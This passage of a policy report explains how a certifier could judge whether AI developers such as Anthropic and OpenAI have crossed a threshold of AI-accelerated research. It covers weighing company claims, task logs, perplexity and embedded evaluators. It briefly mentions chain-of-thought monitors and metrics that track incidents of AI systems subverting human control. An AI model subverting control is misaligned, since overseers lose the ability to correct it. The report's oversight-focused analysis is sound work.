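| "We have not crossed the threshold" | 30% | 98% | 0.31 | 3% |
| "We have crossed the threshold" | 70% | 2% | 35 | 80% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, 100 have crossed the threshold. Of those 100, 95 claim that AI writes most of their code, but so do 720 of the other 900. About 12% of the companies making the claim (95 of 815) have therefore crossed, compared with 10% of the whole group. The certifier learns almost nothing from the claim about whether a company has crossed, even if all the claims are true.

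Of the same 1,000 companies, 912 deny having crossed the threshold, and 30 of them are wrong, so a denial lowers the estimated chance that a company has crossed to about 3%. The other 88 say they have crossed, and 70 of them are right, so an admission raises the estimate to about 80%.

An admission outweighs a denial because companies below the threshold almost never say they have crossed it, while many companies above it still deny it. A denial also can't move the certifier's estimate far, because 91% of the companies issue one, so the certifier already expected it. It still cuts the estimated chance that a company is above the threshold by about two-thirds, which is a much larger change than the claim about code produces.

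Repetition can make a denial look stronger than it is. Anthropic's findings on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 depended on its finding on Opus 5.5, so the three together are worth little more than one denial. If a certifier counted them as independent, these rates would lower a 10% probability to about 0.3%. Similarly, claims from five executives at one company who all quote the same dashboard are worth little more than one claim.

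### If the rates are wrong

Nobody knows the true rates, because companies have made only a handful of findings and outsiders rarely learn which were correct. The certifier has to guess them from what it knows about a company's incentives and habits. These three guesses all start from the same 10%:

| Type of company | Admits a crossing, if crossed | Admits a crossing, if not crossed | Estimate after a denial | Estimate after an admission |
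|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 70% | 2% | 3% | 80% |
| Reluctant to admit | 30% | 2% | 7% | 63% |
| Declares early, to be safe | 90% | 20% | 1% | 33% |

If a company is reluctant to declare a crossing, its denials are nearly worthless as evidence, but its admissions are still strong evidence. If a company tends to declare early, the certifier can rely on a denial but should be more careful with an admission. The estimated probability of a crossing after an admission depends most on how often the company declares one that hasn't happened. If that rate were 10% instead of the 2% in the original example, the estimate would fall from 80% to 44%.

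The rates for the cautious company may fit Anthropic's November declaration better than those in the original example, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and could count a threshold crossing that it only expected.

But by then a certifier would also have had METR's report. If the report had raised the estimate to 50%, the cautious company's admission would raise it to 82%. Even that is a little too high, because METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same data and could have made the same mistake.

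Anthropic's declaration was about the whole company, so it is strong evidence about where the company's research is heading but much weaker evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2. A certifier ruling on that model should start from the finding on the model itself.

How sure a certifier needs to be depends on what it will do. If missing a real crossing is four times as harmful as falsely declaring one, declaring a crossing makes sense once the chance is above 20%. An unnecessary request for records does much less harm. If a missed crossing is 50 times as harmful as that, the certifier should ask for records whenever the chance is above about 2%. In the example, the estimate is still 3% after a denial, so a denial would not be a good reason to stop asking.

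### Which public claims should prompt questions?

Claims about the pace of progress deserve more weight than claims about code, because a company is less likely to make them when they aren't true. Suppose a company that had crossed the threshold would have a 40% chance of saying publicly that AI had doubled its pace of progress, and a company that hadn't would have a 4% chance. The claim would then raise a certifier's estimate that the company had crossed the threshold from 10% to 53%. The claim can be informative even if no company lies, as long as companies still progressing at the old pace usually describe it differently.

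A sudden change in a measure with a fixed definition is also worth asking about. For example, Anthropic estimated that the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The certifier could ask how much the work had already changed within the lower level before it moved up to the higher one. A rise in AI-written code from 80% to 90% is less informative, unless the company can show that it counted the same things both times.

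Statements against a company's interest also deserve a follow-up. When Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its threshold, a certifier could have asked which measurements had changed since the last finding. Lawyers like to include warnings, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But the company had presumably discussed the question, and there would have been documents to request.

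Forecasts, engineers' accounts of their own work, and staff estimates of their own productivity rarely justify a request by themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls behind Anthropic's twelvefold figure very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

### Which records to request

Anthropic has already shown that a developer can hand over most of what a certifier would need. According to Zvi, the material METR received included scores for internal models, training compute, surveys by team, and counts of code and pull requests for the whole company and some research teams. METR also saw spending on AI agents over time and internal documents about research contributions that AI had made on its own.

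| Record | What it would help to establish | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Method for attributing code to AI | Whether the code share has a stable meaning | The unit, the files included, and who gets credit for edited lines |
| Raw survey answers | How confident staff were that a model was below the threshold | Who answered, how long they had used the model, and any answers they later changed |
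| Logs of tasks given to AI agents | How much of the work AI finishes without help | Failed and abandoned tasks, and every human intervention |
| Computing power per experiment | Whether a higher number of experiments means more research | The size and purpose of the experiments |
| Scores over time, including unreleased models | Whether progress has sped up | The baseline period and any change in the tests |
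| Staff numbers and computing power | Whether something other than AI explains a speed-up | When each of them grew |

The flaws in Anthropic's February survey show why a summary of the answers isn't enough. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and a better description of each person's access to the model and how long they had it. A certifier should ask for both the original and the revised answers.

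Task logs are more useful if they include the work that went wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks given to agents get finished, but people had to step in on 50 of those 80. The company could report an 80% success rate, even though the agents completed only 30% of the tasks alone. The 80% is relevant to how much AI speeds up the work, and the 30% to whether AI could replace the people doing it.

Tracking computing power per experiment helps a certifier avoid mistaking a higher count of experiments for faster research. A team with 1,000 units of computing power might go from 100 experiments at 10 units each to 200 experiments at 5 units each. The smaller experiments may be better designed, in which case research is faster, or they may be too small to show what happens in a large model. Someone who knows the field would have to look at a sample to tell which.

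Scores for unreleased models are probably the most important item in the table, because a certifier who sees only released models will always be some months behind.

Even with all the scores, some doubt would remain. Infobae reports METR's own warning that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. A certifier could address this second problem by asking for the result with several baseline periods, and by refusing to rely on it if the choice of baseline changed whether the threshold was crossed.

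### Algorithmic efficiency and research spending

In its May review, METR suggested that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research, because these could give earlier signs of a change. METR's own studies have since used both kinds of data.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If training a model to a certain score took 900 chip-days with January's methods and takes 300 with July's, efficiency has tripled in six months. A company can test this on small models before it spends months building a large one, so a change could show up well before a finished product has benchmark scores.

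The measure fits what seems to be happening. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus wrote that greater efficiency appears to be a very large component of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). However, a method that saves computing power in small models may save much less in large ones. Some improvements also let a model do things that the old methods couldn't do with any realistic amount of computing power, so a ratio between the two isn't meaningful.

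Spending is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Willison describes a chart, published by OpenAI in September, that shows the median researcher's daily AI use rising from about $150 in June to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A fourfold rise in use within weeks shows that researchers found the new model worth using, or that the company encouraged them to use it, but it doesn't show that they made discoveries four times as fast.

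Spending data are most useful for ruling out other explanations. If a company's progress doubles in a year when it also doubles its research staff and chips, AI may have contributed nothing. If staff and chips both stayed flat, AI is a much more likely cause. METR used such data to rule out training compute as the cause at Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Data on time use would be especially helpful. If researchers used to spend 40% of their week coding and now spend 5%, a certifier could see what they do with the other 35% and which tasks AI hasn't taken over. Collecting it would take only a short weekly record from a sample of staff, though people may record their time carelessly.

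Developers don't yet report any of these measures in the same way. Business Today reports that OpenAI has argued for international standards that would "create shared definitions of high-quality evidence." Until such definitions exist, a certifier can more safely compare a company with its own past than with its competitors.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a single number that all developers could report. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts tokens in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better.

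To calculate it, a developer looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

**log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n**

Here, p₁ is the probability the model gave the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and a log-perplexity of about 1.39.

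The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives several of OpenAI's values. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these typical probabilities (strictly, geometric means) for the correct token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
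| A later model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

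Publishing the number gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so the proposal is probably not just an advertisement. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

The biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Much of the recent improvement in AI came from later training that taught models to reason step by step. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A certifier who had watched only perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

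Scores from different developers aren't directly comparable either, an objection that PYMNTS attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. This is partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative log-probabilities of the tokens add up to 20 for each model. If one model splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would also have to use the same test text.

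OpenAI's test text makes that difficult because it comes from the company's internal codebase. Other developers can't use it without seeing OpenAI's code, and once they saw it, they could train on it. If OpenAI's earlier models wrote some of that code, its later models may also predict it unusually well. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits the test data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but doesn't rule it out.

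Perplexity has a floor because some text is impossible to predict with certainty, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 could therefore matter far more than the equally large fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This makes it hard to convert Anthropic's "twice the pace" into a rate of decline in perplexity.

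A certifier could best use perplexity as one record among several, comparing models from the same developer on the same text. Mowshowitz thinks the recent part of OpenAI's curve should increase confidence that progress is accelerating, and a steeper fall in perplexity is some evidence of that. But a certifier can't tell from the fall alone whether it was caused by AI, more chips or a person's good idea.

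### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have announced by the end of November that these evaluators had started. METR's study at Anthropic doesn't count, because McCandlish told ETV Bharat that it began well before the commitment and was separate from it.

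It isn't clear what the evaluators would be allowed to see. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on November 30 Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators with "employee-like access." Under such a law, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block a company from releasing a model, using it internally or training it. That would go much further than a voluntary arrangement, but it is only a proposal.

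Most employees at an AI company can't see everything. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. This is sensible protection against theft, but it means that an evaluator with employee-like access might not see the models and methods that matter most to a research threshold. The terms of access should name the records and systems that evaluators can use, including unreleased models.

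What evaluators are allowed to tell a certifier matters as much as what they see. Anthropic worries that the details in METR's report could help competitors, but this is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator or auditor bound to secrecy than from the public. Zvi has suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A certifier could read the unredacted evidence, publish its conclusion, and say which parts depend on evidence the public can't check.

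Evaluators would also need some protection from the company they work in. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to come back next year has a reason to avoid offending it. A fixed term that the company can't cut short over a finding it dislikes would reduce that pressure.
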